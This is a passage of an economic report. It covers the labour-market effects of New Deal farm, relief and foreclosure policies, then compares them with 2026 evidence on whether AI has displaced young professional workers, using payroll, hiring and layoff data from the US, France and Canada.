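Most of these studies measure the effects of New Deal spending while it was under way. *Effects of New Deal Spending and the Downturns of the 1930s* (Liu and Fishback, 2016) instead examines how men were doing in 1939 and 1940, and is the first study to separate public works from relief.

Men in counties with more public works earned more per week and per year in private jobs, mainly because they worked longer hours. Their hourly pay was no higher. They were no more likely to have a private job, but they were more likely to have kept a skilled job or moved up to one since 1930. In counties with more relief spending, men were less likely to have a private job, and those who had one earned about 1 percent less. More had also moved down to less skilled work. Higher AAA spending was also associated with lower earnings and fewer private jobs.

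The poor result for relief may be partly due to timing. In the final version of their study, Liu and Fishback (2018) note that the main relief agency laid off many workers in 1939, just before the census. They also find that counties hit hard by the slumps of 1929–33 and 1937–38 were still suffering in 1940, and that public works had offset only part of the damage.

| Programme | Share of New Deal grants | Rise in state income per extra dollar | Migration | Private earnings in 1939–40 |
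|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief | About half | 88 cents to $1.10, together with public works | Drew people in | Slightly lower |
| Public works | 18 percent | 88 cents to $1.10, together with relief | Drew people in | Higher per week and year |
| AAA | 11 percent | 15 cents at most | Slight net loss of people | Lower |

These results are all national or urban. The closest evidence for the Plains is Hornbeck's comparison of 1939 wages. The gap between people from badly and lightly eroded counties was small on average, but it varied with government spending there. In badly eroded counties with AAA spending one standard deviation above average, men's wages were about 6 percent lower than erosion alone would predict. Where public works spending was equally far above average, they were about 4 percent higher, while relief spending made little difference.

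Hornbeck's explanation is that the AAA reduced demand for manual labour by taking land out of production, while public works increased it. This fits the other studies well, but the finding is uncertain. Both estimates fall just short of conventional statistical significance, and neither pattern appears among women or among men from moderately eroded counties. More AAA money also went to places with large farms and crops covered by the programme, where workers may have fared worse for other reasons when the soil blew away.

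### Help for displaced farm families

M. L. Wilson, a Montana farm economist who helped design the New Deal, had watched drought and falling prices drive settlers off land that they should never have tried to farm. According to *Recovering the Agricultural New Deal*, he wanted the government both to rescue commercial farming by paying farmers to plant less and to buy out small farmers and tenants on poor land, resettling them on homesteads where they could feed themselves. The payments became one of the largest New Deal programmes, while resettlement remained a minor one.

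The government lent money to farm families who had been living on relief and whom no other lender would accept. The main relief agency ran these loans first, then the new Resettlement Administration took them over in 1935, followed by the Farm Security Administration in 1937. Borrowers needed no collateral, but they had to draw up a plan for supporting themselves again and accept training in better farming methods. They could repay partly in produce. Once a family was doing better, it could apply for a second loan to buy its own farm. Tenants, sharecroppers and labourers were all eligible for this second loan.

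Farm Security Administration loans were probably the most suitable help on offer for the people the AAA had displaced, because a landless family had little chance of buying land any other way. But the agency's share of New Deal lending was probably no more than a few percent. Farmers received nearly 45 percent of all New Deal loan money, but almost all of that came from the Farm Credit Administration and the Commodity Credit Corporation, which mainly served established farmers.

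It is hard to say whether the loans worked. Fishback's 2016 review of dozens of studies covers them in one sentence, in its discussion of farm lending. Fishback and colleagues combined the loans with ordinary farm credit in their work on tractors, so their result does not isolate the effect on poor borrowers. A study of the families themselves would also have to account for selection, because officials chose people with a workable plan, who might have recovered without a loan.

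The Farm Security Administration also ran camps for migrant farm workers in California. The camps gave families somewhere clean to live while they followed the harvest, but did not provide land or steady work. The camps also greatly influenced how the public saw Dust Bowl migrants.

Most displaced families therefore depended on ordinary relief, which reached only some of them. Fishback examined the counties with at least 50 Black residents and found that about 12 percent of rural families, Black and white alike, were receiving federal relief in October 1933. Black families were much poorer on average, so equal rates did not mean that relief matched need. New Deal funding over the decade also ranged from nearly $900 per person in parts of the mountain West to about $100 in parts of the South. The South had the lowest incomes in the country and most of the displaced sharecroppers, but states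 usually had to propose projects and help pay for them, and some southern leaders did not try very hard to get the money.

### Farm workers left out of the new protections

Two laws of 1935 gave American workers lasting protection, but both left out farm labourers. The Social Security Act created a national old-age pension but excluded agricultural, domestic and self-employed workers. These exclusions shut out 65 percent of Black workers and 45 percent of native-born white workers, based on the jobs they held in 1930. The National Labor Relations Act, usually called the Wagner Act, protected workers' right to join a union and bargain with an employer, but it did not apply to agricultural labourers.

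Many families whom the AAA had pushed out of sharecropping became wage hands just as Congress was giving other wage earners rights that farmhands would not have. An Oklahoma tenant who became a fruit picker in California still had no pension, and federal law did not protect him if he joined a strike.

### Soil conservation and the size of farms

The government had more success in preventing another Dust Bowl. In a 2004 study, the economists Zeynep Hansen and Gary Libecap blame the severity of the erosion partly on small farms. A farmer who left some land unplanted or planted rows to break the wind paid the whole cost, but much of the benefit went to neighbours downwind, whose fields his soil would otherwise have buried. The owner of a very large farm would have kept more of that benefit, because the next field downwind was often his own. Small farmers also needed to plant nearly all their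 land to make a living. They therefore did too little to control erosion, and a farmer who took precautions could still lose his crop to dust from next door.

From 1937, soil conservation districts enabled farmers to act together, so that one farmer's precautions would not be wasted because the neighbours had taken none. The AAA's successor programme also paid for conservation after 1935. Fishback reports that Hansen and Libecap found that the weather of the 1970s resembled that of the 1930s, but that better farming methods prevented large dust storms from forming.

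Part of the improvement in soil protection came from larger farms, which the AAA's conservation payments had encouraged. But larger farms also meant that fewer families could make a living on the Plains.

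## What did stopping foreclosures achieve, and what did it cost?

The laws that stopped foreclosures helped small farms survive, while the AAA encouraged farms to grow larger. Between 1933 and 1935, 25 states passed foreclosure moratoria that temporarily stopped lenders from seizing mortgaged property. The federal government also refinanced hundreds of thousands of farm mortgages, and two bankruptcy acts let some insolvent farmers stay on their land. The most detailed study of the moratoria finds that the country had perhaps 250,000 more farms because of them, but that these farms were smaller and had less machinery. It finds no reliable evidence that the moratoria kept people from moving away.

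### A year or two of grace

By early 1933 farmers were already stopping foreclosures themselves. Neighbours frightened outside bidders away from auctions, and crowds marched on state capitols. Iowa passed the first foreclosure moratorium of the Depression on 8 February 1933 (Wheelock 2008, *Government Response to Home Mortgage Distress*). Seven of the ten Plains states soon had one. New Mexico did not, although its rate of distress transfers was among the highest in the region.

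The laws postponed debts without cancelling them. *The Economic Consequences of Foreclosure Suspensions in the Great Depression* (Drall and Rawcliffe, 2026) lists the terms state by state. Laws in 24 of the 25 states allowed foreclosures to be delayed. Twelve states lengthened the redemption period, the time after a forced sale in which the former owner could recover the farm by paying off the whole debt. Nineteen limited what a lender could claim from a farmer's other property if the sale didn't cover the debt. The relief lasted 18 months in Texas, two years in Oklahoma and more than four years in North Dakota.

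A farmer who wanted more time usually had to persuade a judge that he could save the farm, and had to pay something like rent in the meantime. L. E. Julius bought his farm in 1929 and lost it at a sheriff's sale in 1934, but he still had livestock and machinery, and a federal land bank had promised him a $7,500 loan. Iowa's supreme court saw a "reasonable probability" that he would recover the farm and gave him more time. Minnesota's supreme court refused an extension to Mary Bukowski, a widow with 200 acres who had paid nothing for five years, owed more than $1,300 in taxes and had not looked for a new loan.

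Most borrowers never went to court. In Minnesota, fewer than 5 percent of eligible borrowers applied for formal relief, and most of the rest reached agreements with lenders who wanted to avoid a lawsuit. Much of the moratoria's effect probably came from giving farmers more bargaining power in these private talks.

### Could a state change a private contract?

The US Constitution forbids states from impairing contracts, and courts had long read this as a ban on this kind of debt relief. In 1827 Chief Justice John Marshall warned that such interference would "destroy all confidence between man and man". From the Civil War to the 1890s, courts repeatedly struck down state laws that delayed foreclosure.

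The Supreme Court changed course in *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934). Minnesota's law let courts extend the redemption period until as late as May 1935 if the borrower paid for the use of the property in the meantime. The Blaisdells had to pay $40 a month, which went first to taxes and upkeep and then to the lender. The Court upheld the law because the law responded to an emergency, served a public purpose, lasted a limited time and protected the lender's interests under a judge's supervision.

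Those conditions mattered to the Court. A year later it struck down an Arkansas law that extended the wait before a foreclosure sale from about two months to at least two and a half years, then gave borrowers four more years to redeem the property. Borrowers could stay throughout without paying interest, rent or taxes, and did not have to show hardship. In 1938 Nebraska's highest court struck down an extension of that state's moratorium, ruling that a continuing depression was no longer an emergency.

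Congress went further than the state moratoria with the Frazier-Lemke Farm Bankruptcy Act of 1934. The act let federal courts halt foreclosure on a bankrupt farmer for five years and reduce his debt to the current value of the land, so the lender would permanently lose part of the loan. The Supreme Court unanimously struck it down in 1935 for taking lenders' property without compensation. That same year, Congress passed a new version that shortened the halt to three years and gave lenders more protection, and the Court upheld it in 1937.

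Few farmers used bankruptcy. Courts recorded only 4,464 farm bankruptcies in 1934. A case took more than eight months on average and cost over $200, the value of more than 500 bushels of wheat at the 1932 price. Many farmers also did not know what the law offered them.

### The government as lender

A moratorium helped only if the farmer could pay when it ended, and for many that meant finding a new loan. From May 1933 the federal government provided such loans. *A Primer on Farm Mortgage Debt Relief Programs during the 1930s* (Rose 2013) describes two linked programmes. The twelve regional Federal Land Banks, which dated from 1916, offered long-term first mortgages on cautious terms. The Land Bank Commissioner, the official who regulated them, began lending to farmers who owed too much to qualify for those mortgages, often through a second mortgage on the same farm.

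The government cut interest rates and let borrowers put off repaying the principal. Most land bank borrowers paid 4.5 percent at first and 3.5 percent from 1935. At 3.5 percent, interest on the $4,900 loan that had cost a wheat farmer about $300 a year came to about $172. Land bank borrowers owed no principal until July 1938, and after that they typically had decades to repay it, which removed the danger of the old short loans.

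Appraisers also valued land at what it would fetch in "normal" times, which the law defined by the years 1909 to 1914, instead of at its 1933 price. A farmer whose land had temporarily lost half its value could therefore still borrow against it. Neither programme forgave debt, but some private lenders forgave part of what they were owed so they could collect the rest. In 1933, 18 percent of the Commissioner's new borrowers had their debts reduced this way, by an average of 23 percent.

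By the end of 1935 farmers had filed more than a million applications, and 68 percent of applicants got a loan. At their peak in the mid-1930s the two programmes held about 40 percent of the country's farm mortgage debt. Many borrowers fell behind again once principal payments began, and at the end of 1938, 20 percent of land bank loans and 28 percent of the Commissioner's loans were delinquent. Yet only about 9 percent of all loans ended in foreclosure, partly because officials kept easing terms and partly because the Second World War raised crop and land prices.

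### A market with no buyers

The argument for a moratorium is that a forced sale in 1933 might pass the land to somebody less able to farm it. The best buyer is normally a neighbour who knows the land and already has the equipment to work it, but that year the neighbours were broke too. Farmers voluntarily sold only 16 farms per 1,000 in 1933, fewer than half as many as changed hands through distress. A pause could also leave lenders better off as a group, because forced sales drove down land prices even though each lender had a reason to foreclose quickly.

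Critics replied that if a state had suspended foreclosures once, lenders would expect it to do so again, and would charge more or lend less. According to Wheelock, a 1984 study by Alston found that private lenders made significantly fewer farm loans in moratorium states and tended to charge more for them. Randal Rucker later found that banks and individual lenders cut back more than insurance companies, which already had safer borrowers.

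The second objection is that a moratorium protects the farms least able to survive. If a farm is too small to support a family even at normal prices, saving it delays a merger that will probably happen anyway and keeps the family in a poor line of work.

### Comparing counties

States with moratoria had more foreclosures to start with, so simply comparing them with other states would be misleading. Because a moratorium should matter most where many farms had mortgages, Drall and Rawcliffe instead compare heavily and lightly mortgaged counties, in states with and without a moratorium, before and after 1930.

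In a made-up example, the number of farms in a state with a moratorium rises by 4 percent in heavily mortgaged counties and falls by 2 percent in lightly mortgaged ones, a gap of six percentage points. If the gap in a state without a moratorium is one point, the moratorium's estimated effect is the other five. This estimate assumes that the two gaps would have moved together without the laws, as they mostly did before 1930.

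As a check, the study repeats the comparison using only 476 counties along borders where one state had a moratorium and its neighbour did not. Counties on the two sides were much alike in 1930, except that farmers on the moratorium side paid slightly lower interest. The border comparison gives a larger effect on farm numbers than the national one. The result also holds after adjusting for New Deal spending and Dust Bowl erosion, although the worst-eroded counties in moratorium states lost many farms.

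### What the extra farms were like

A foreclosure moratorium left about 15 percent more farms in the most heavily mortgaged quarter of counties, or roughly 300 more in a typical county, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. The study's headline figure is at least 250,000 more farms nationwide, but its detailed estimate is less firm, at 125,000 to 262,000 for those heavily mortgaged counties.

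Rucker and Alston (1986) gave a lower estimate in *The Effectiveness of Government Policies to Alleviate Agricultural Distress*. They concluded that the moratoria, federal lending and the AAA together saved between 146,000 and 218,000 farms from failure. Three months earlier, they had put the total as high as one million, which shows how much such figures depend on the model. They would also count a farm as failed if a lender took it and rented it back to the same family, whereas Drall and Rawcliffe would count it as surviving.

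Drall and Rawcliffe find that the moratoria had no measurable effect on whether farmers remained owners. The moratoria seem to have preserved working farms more than families' ownership of them. This may also explain why the extra farms appear in the 1940 census but not in the 1935 census, when most of the moratoria were in force. A foreclosed farm stayed in the count until somebody merged it with another.

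The average farm in the most exposed counties was worth about a fifth less than it would otherwise have been, but the total value of farmland in those counties did not fall, and the value per acre rose slightly. There were 15 percent more farms on the same area of land, so the average farm was 13 percent smaller, which explains much of its lower value.

Better evidence of a downside comes from how farmers used the land. Drall and Rawcliffe's estimates imply that, in moratorium states, a county with mortgages on 63 percent of its farms had about 12 percent less machinery per acre of cropland than one with 43 percent, and sold about 9 percent less per acre. Farmers in the more heavily mortgaged county ploughed more land, but more of their crops failed and total output hardly changed. Government soil experts advised farmers on the Plains to do the opposite.

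### Dearer loans and farmers' children

The evidence on borrowing costs is weaker than the study's summary suggests. According to the summary, the moratoria raised local mortgage rates by roughly 10 percent (from 6 percent to 6.6 percent, for example), but other passages put the rise at 9 percent or 4 percent. The increase appears when border counties are compared, but not when all counties are. Farm mortgage rates were falling across the country in these years, so where the moratoria had an effect, rates fell less than they otherwise would have. Still, the direction of the effect agrees with Alston's earlier finding. Banks failed at similar rates in states with and without moratoria, so Drall and Rawcliffe attribute the higher mortgage rates to lenders' fear of another moratorium and to the riskier farms that had survived.

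The moratoria also slightly slowed the movement out of farming. Drall and Rawcliffe traced men from the 1930 census to the 1940 census, again comparing counties where 43 percent of farms had mortgages with counties where 63 percent did. In moratorium states, the share of farm workers who stayed in agriculture was 0.8 percentage points higher in the more heavily mortgaged counties, and the share who moved into manufacturing was 0.14 points lower.

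Farmers' children were about 5 percent more likely to be working in agriculture in 1950 and about 2.5 percent more likely to have taken over the family farm. They were also less likely to work in manufacturing, but that difference shrinks and becomes statistically insignificant after adjustment for age, race and the local economy. The sample includes only children who still lived in the same county 20 years later, so it cannot show whether the moratoria made moves to factory jobs in Detroit or Los Angeles less common.

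The moratoria's estimated effects on overall migration are small, and they have the opposite sign in the border counties. The moratoria did not clearly slow migration out of the Plains or anywhere else.

Drall and Rawcliffe say they cannot judge whether the moratoria did more good than harm. They measure costs that lasted for decades, but not the value to a family of keeping its home in 1933 or the benefit to neighbours of avoiding a forced sale. They add that nobody in 1933 could have foreseen the factory boom that followed the war. The effect on interest rates may not carry over to today, because governments that pause debts now often compensate lenders, and the states did not.

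### Buying the loans instead

For nonfarm homes, the federal government paid lenders instead of making them wait. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), which Congress created in 1933, bought about one million troubled mortgages by 1936 and gave the borrowers new loans. It refinanced roughly one in five mortgaged owner-occupied homes. Lenders received government-backed bonds in exchange for loans that might never have been repaid in full.

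| | Federal Land Banks | Land Bank Commissioner | HOLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 4.5–5 percent, then 3.5–4 from 1935 | 5 percent, then 4 from 1937 and 3.5 from 1940 | 5 percent, then 4.5 from 1939 |
| Usual length of loan | 36 years | 13 years, later 20 or more | 15 years, later 20 or more |
| Largest loan | 50 percent of land value plus 20 percent of buildings | 75 percent of total value | 80 percent of total value |
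| Share ending in foreclosure | About 10 percent | About 7 percent | About 20 percent |
| Treasury payments to lower interest | $265 million | $57 million | None |

The HOLC foreclosed more often than the land banks because it accepted only borrowers in distress, whereas the land banks gave easier terms to all their existing customers. Nearly half of all applications to the HOLC were rejected or withdrawn, often because the applicant earned too little to repay even an easier loan.

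Fishback concludes that the HOLC helped support house prices and home ownership at fairly low cost to taxpayers, though it rescued lenders at least as much as borrowers. Over its life it earned $352 million from operations and lost $338 million, mainly on defaults. Rose objects that such accounts ignore the cost to the Treasury of tying up money for years. After allowing for that delay, Rose puts the cost of the two farm programmes at about 6.5 percent of their assets, all of it from subsidised interest. Both rescues were also lucky, because wartime incomes and rising property prices turned many loans that had looked doubtful in 1938 into sound ones.

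## How far has AI displaced professional workers?

By late 2026, AI had not displaced professional workers on a scale that national statistics can detect. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, although hiring had stalled. The clearest change is that fewer young people in the United States and France are finding work in the occupations where AI is most useful. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Most of the change comes from employers not hiring graduates rather than cutting existing jobs, so it is not displacement of the kind that evicted tenant farmers experienced.

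### What makes a job "exposed"

Payroll records show that a job has disappeared but not whether AI now does the work. Researchers therefore rank occupations by AI exposure, the share of tasks that AI systems can do or speed up. They check whether employment has grown more slowly in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed.

Some rankings rely on a rater's estimate of how far a language model could do the tasks that O*NET, a US database of occupations, lists for each job. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) mainly uses a ranking of this kind, with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 as the rater. It also uses the Anthropic Economic Index, which counts how often people ask Anthropic's model, Claude, for help with each task. The index separates requests that hand the work over to Claude from those where the person keeps working on it with Claude's help.

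Employers in highly exposed occupations may not have adopted AI, and those that do may not want fewer workers. The GPT-4 ratings may also be out of date, since that model came out in 2023 and later ones can do much more. Exposure also rises with schooling. In every occupation in the least exposed fifth of American occupations, at most 35 percent of workers are college graduates. Comparing the most and least exposed occupations therefore partly means comparing office work with manual work.

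Many workers exposed to AI are clerks rather than professionals. In France, economists at HEC Paris and the Banque de France count about 4.5 million employees in the most exposed jobs, with accounting, administrative and secretarial staff at the top of the list. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA* that women hold 63 percent of these jobs but only 49.5 percent of all jobs.

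### The 19 percent gap

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They divide occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, then compare 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths with people of the same age in the other three.

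Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. If each set of occupations had started with 100 young workers, the more exposed set would have ended with 89 and the less exposed set with 110. The headline figure of 19 percent is how far 89 falls below 110, so nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9 percent.

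The comparison can also count the same person twice. A graduate who can't find a job in an accounts office and takes a warehouse job instead lowers the first number and raises the second. So even if AI had caused the whole gap, it would not have put 19 percent of these young people out of work.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 percent. Across all ages, employment rose by about 6 percent in the whole sample and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth.

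The best sign that AI plays some part is that young workers' employment has shrunk in occupations where people mostly hand work over to Claude, but not in those where they mostly use it as an aid. An occupation one standard deviation higher on the measure of handing work over had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower among 22- to 25-year-olds, and the effect fades with age. In occupations where people mostly use Claude as an aid, workers over 40 did slightly better than others. The decline in the most exposed jobs was also steepest, at about 19 percent, in the states that use Claude most, though those states may differ in other ways.

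The gap was 15 percent in July 2025 by the same measure. Fortune (2026) described it as growing by roughly half a percentage point a month, but the July 2025 and June 2026 figures imply a little over a third of a point.

ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked it against the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for the youngest workers between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but 2.2 in the survey, which is small enough to be due to chance. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, perhaps partly because the Census Bureau had changed how it weights the survey. The gap in office industries is probably real,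 but 19 percent looks too high for young Americans in general.

### Fewer openings or more dismissals?

In the ADP data, the employment gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs after 2022, and the fall was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Hyman and colleagues of unemployment claims in California, which found tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

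*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that in France, too, hiring of young people on permanent contracts had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds fell by 28.3 percent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 percent in the least exposed, a gap that narrows with age. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss for young people at 75,000 permanent contracts a year.

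These figures are similar to the American ones, but they measure hires, while the 19 percent measures people in work. Suppose a firm has 100 young employees and normally hires 20 a year to replace 20 who leave. If it hires only 16, a fall of 20 percent, its young workforce shrinks by 4 percent, or not at all if four fewer people leave. Bergeaud and colleagues find that departures did fall, so firms probably hired less partly because fewer jobs came open. They also find that firms using AI intensively have about the same total employment as other firms.

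In Canada, hiring of young people has fallen most in jobs with little exposure to AI. CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports on a Statistics Canada study that used labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026. The study compared the six months before ChatGPT's launch with the six months before August 2026. For people aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4 percent to 3.3 percent in jobs with low exposure, and from 3.2 percent to 3 percent in jobs where AI might substitute for workers. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the jobs where it might substitute for workers.

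Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, points to American tariffs and sudden changes in immigration, among other causes that are hard to separate from AI. In an earlier paper, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) also noted that some of the trends had begun before AI was widely available. The Bank of Canada is slightly more inclined to see an effect. In *Les premiers signes d’un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l’IA*, it reports little evidence of a large effect but some signs that certain people are finding it harder to get work in exposed occupations.

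Weak hiring can do serious harm even without mass layoffs. The Canadian research centre CSLS (2026) attributes more than 89 percent of the recent rise in Canada's youth unemployment to weak hiring, whatever its cause. Some young Canadians who have been out of work for a long time can now expect to wait almost a year for a job, more than twice as long as in 2023. An Irish government report quoted by Gizmodo finds that AI has changed Ireland's labour market mainly through hiring "rather than through the displacement of existing workers".

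An employer can save a salary by leaving a vacancy unfilled, which draws as little notice as a landlord letting a tenant's lease run out, but the person who loses out is someone who has not yet started work. The closest counterparts in the history of Plains farming are the farmers' children who went straight into other work.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

The effects of generative AI on employment are hard to separate from those of higher interest rates. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. When borrowing costs more, companies postpone expansion, and they usually stop hiring before they lay anyone off. This affects young people most because more of them are looking for a first job. Higher rates could therefore reduce junior openings while employment for everyone else stayed stable, even if nobody used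 AI.

Over-hiring during the pandemic would have a similar effect. A firm that hired two years' worth of junior staff in 2021 would have little reason to recruit in 2023, and its headcount would shrink as people left.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues test these explanations by adjusting for other characteristics of each occupation. The figures below compare employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, at firms they could follow from 2018.

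| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 |
| All three together | 8.0 (could be chance) |

The interest-rate test is limited because its measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries. It may miss how higher rates affected software firms or consultancies. The timing is better evidence against the interest-rate explanation, because the gap kept widening until the middle of 2026 while rates peaked, levelled off and then fell.

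Over-hiring during the pandemic explains part of the decline. By mid-2020, exposed occupations had gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed, compared with 2018–19. They have since lost about 30 points. The pandemic gain had disappeared by November 2022, and exposed occupations are now about 17 points below their 2018–19 position. Firms might hire too few people for a while after hiring too many, but more than three years is a long time for that to last.

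Researchers disagree about whether remote work explains the connection between AI and junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler found in online professional profiles and job advertisements that the connection weakened greatly once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with the ADP data and still found the connection.

Education is the most serious difficulty, since adjusting for it halves the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the adjustment may remove some of AI's real effect, because language models are best at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach. But pandemic school closures may also have left recent graduates less prepared, and demand for graduates may have weakened for other reasons. In occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have degrees, employment fell overall, with only small differences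 between more and less exposed occupations. The contrast is clearer in occupations with few graduates. AI exposure is therefore a poor predictor of which professional occupations have shrunk.

AI probably accounts for some of the fall in junior hiring, since no other explanation predicts that losses would be concentrated where people hand whole tasks to a model. A reasonable estimate of the relative gap in the ADP sample is about 9 to 18 points, but AI may account for only part of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

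### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, and the total is a little over 0.1 percent of the roughly 160 million jobs on American payrolls.

Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. A chief executive who hired too many people in 2021, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the firm more efficient. DG Trésor, the French finance ministry's economics department, finds that the first redundancies attributed to AI are mainly in finance and information technology, but notes that AI is sometimes a cover for other reasons. A firm might also cut staff to pay for investment in AI, even though the software would not be doing the work of the people who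 left.

The count can also be too low. A company may not disclose AI's role in layoffs, to avoid angering its staff or customers. More importantly, layoff counts exclude people whom a firm decided not to hire. Gizmodo reports that PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people by 2026, and that its global chairman gave AI as the reason. This is also a company's own explanation, but even if it is entirely true, Goldman's 208,000 does not include the people PwC decided not to hire.

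Surveys of firms are less alarming than layoff announcements. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* cites a Statistics Canada finding that almost 90 percent of firms that had adopted AI reported no change in employment. In a euro-area survey that the Banque de France (2026) analysed, manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect their workforce to grow faster. This does not show that AI creates jobs, because thriving firms may have more money to spend on AI. Looking further ahead, the roughly 7,000 French firms surveyed by Genre and Parpais (2026) expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

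### From software to mathematics

Software development is the profession where people most often see AI displacing workers, but it also has the most competing explanations. Insee's *With the rise of generative artificial intelligence, digital investment is contributing more* (2026) reports that employment in information technology is declining in both France and the United States. In Canada, the hiring rate in jobs that involve a lot of coding fell from above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021 to 2.5 percent in 2022 and 1.9 percent in 2026, so most of the drop came before ChatGPT. In 2022, American firms also lost the right to deduct software development costs from their taxable income immediately, which made programmers more expensive.

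AI may still have displaced some programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a substantial fall in employment among the youngest developers. But the overall gap hardly changes when they exclude all computer occupations, so it does not depend on what happened in software.

Customer support is a cleaner case because nobody has suggested that a comparable hiring boom or tax change affected it. The number of young customer service representatives at ADP's clients has fallen since ChatGPT's launch, while the number of older ones has held steady or grown, according to SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research. These are seldom professional jobs, but they suggest what may happen when a model can handle routine requests and difficult ones still require an experienced worker.

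Finance has had some of the first redundancies attributed to AI and, at least when grouped with professional and information services, a wide gap in junior employment. It also employs many of the clerks near the top of the rankings, such as tellers and bookkeepers. The industry's figures could therefore worsen considerably before AI displaces many analysts or fund managers.

The payroll data are much less useful for law and translation. The GPT-4 ratings give lawyers relatively low exposure, which would put them closer to the comparison group than to the exposed group. American lawyers also usually qualify at about 25 or later, so a study of 22- to 25-year-olds would miss a collapse in junior hiring at law firms. Many translators are self-employed, so a sample of full-time employees cannot show whether they have lost most of their commissions.

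Academic mathematics has an even longer apprenticeship, and the newest evidence there is about expectations. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results, so a later survey might have found more pessimism.

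Mathematicians are well placed to judge what AI can do in their field, but they have no special knowledge of how many posts universities will fund. Many of those posts exist because students need teaching. The survey suggests that some people may choose to leave or never apply, but it does not show that any mathematician has lost a job to AI.

### Faster than the tractor?

Generative AI has spread much faster than the tractor did. In 1940, 23 years after Ford began selling the Fordson, only 23 percent of American farms had a tractor. Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI in early 2026, less than three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys showing that the share of American workers using it has approached 50 percent.

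However, counting as a user takes less commitment for AI than for a tractor. A farmer who bought a tractor had spent a large sum and usually reorganised the farm around it, whereas a firm in the French survey counts as a user even if it is only experimenting. Only 31 percent of users, or about one in five of all the firms surveyed, said they had already seen productivity gains. Even counting only those firms, AI would have reached a fifth of firms in a fraction of the time tractors took to reach a similar share of farms. Leaving out the smallest firms slightly exaggerates AI's lead, since large farms also bought tractors long before small ones did.

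A technology can spread quickly without displacing workers quickly. The flat, mechanised farm counties lost people only when the slump came, and the AI figures come from years without a comparable slump. If firms are learning to manage with fewer junior staff, the effect may appear suddenly in the next recession. Low unemployment in 2026 is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

### How general displacement would appear in the figures

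Each of the usual measures would respond differently if AI began to displace professionals of all ages.

| Measure | Reading in 2026 | Likely change under general displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Young workers in exposed jobs, compared with peers | 19 percent lower in June | Could widen or narrow |
| Employment at ages 35–49 in exposed jobs | About 10 percent above November 2022 | Would fall |
| Rate at which exposed workers leave or lose jobs | Below its 2022 level | Would rise |
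| Base pay in exposed jobs | Little different from other jobs | Would probably grow more slowly, after a delay |
| Layoffs that companies attribute to AI | 208,000 since May 2023 | Would rise, but could also rise without displacement |
| US unemployment rate | 4.0 percent in November | Would rise unless people took worse jobs or stopped looking |

The 19 percent gap would be a poor warning sign because it also depends on what happens in the less exposed occupations used for comparison. If AI began to reduce hiring there too, the gap could narrow while young people's prospects got worse. The gap could also widen without any further loss of exposed jobs if rejected graduates moved into the less exposed occupations.

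The unemployment rate could also understate displacement. By 1940 it was barely higher in the worst-eroded counties of the Plains than in lightly eroded ones, because so many people had left. An accountant displaced by AI who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, and one who retires at 58 is outside the labour force, so neither raises the rate.

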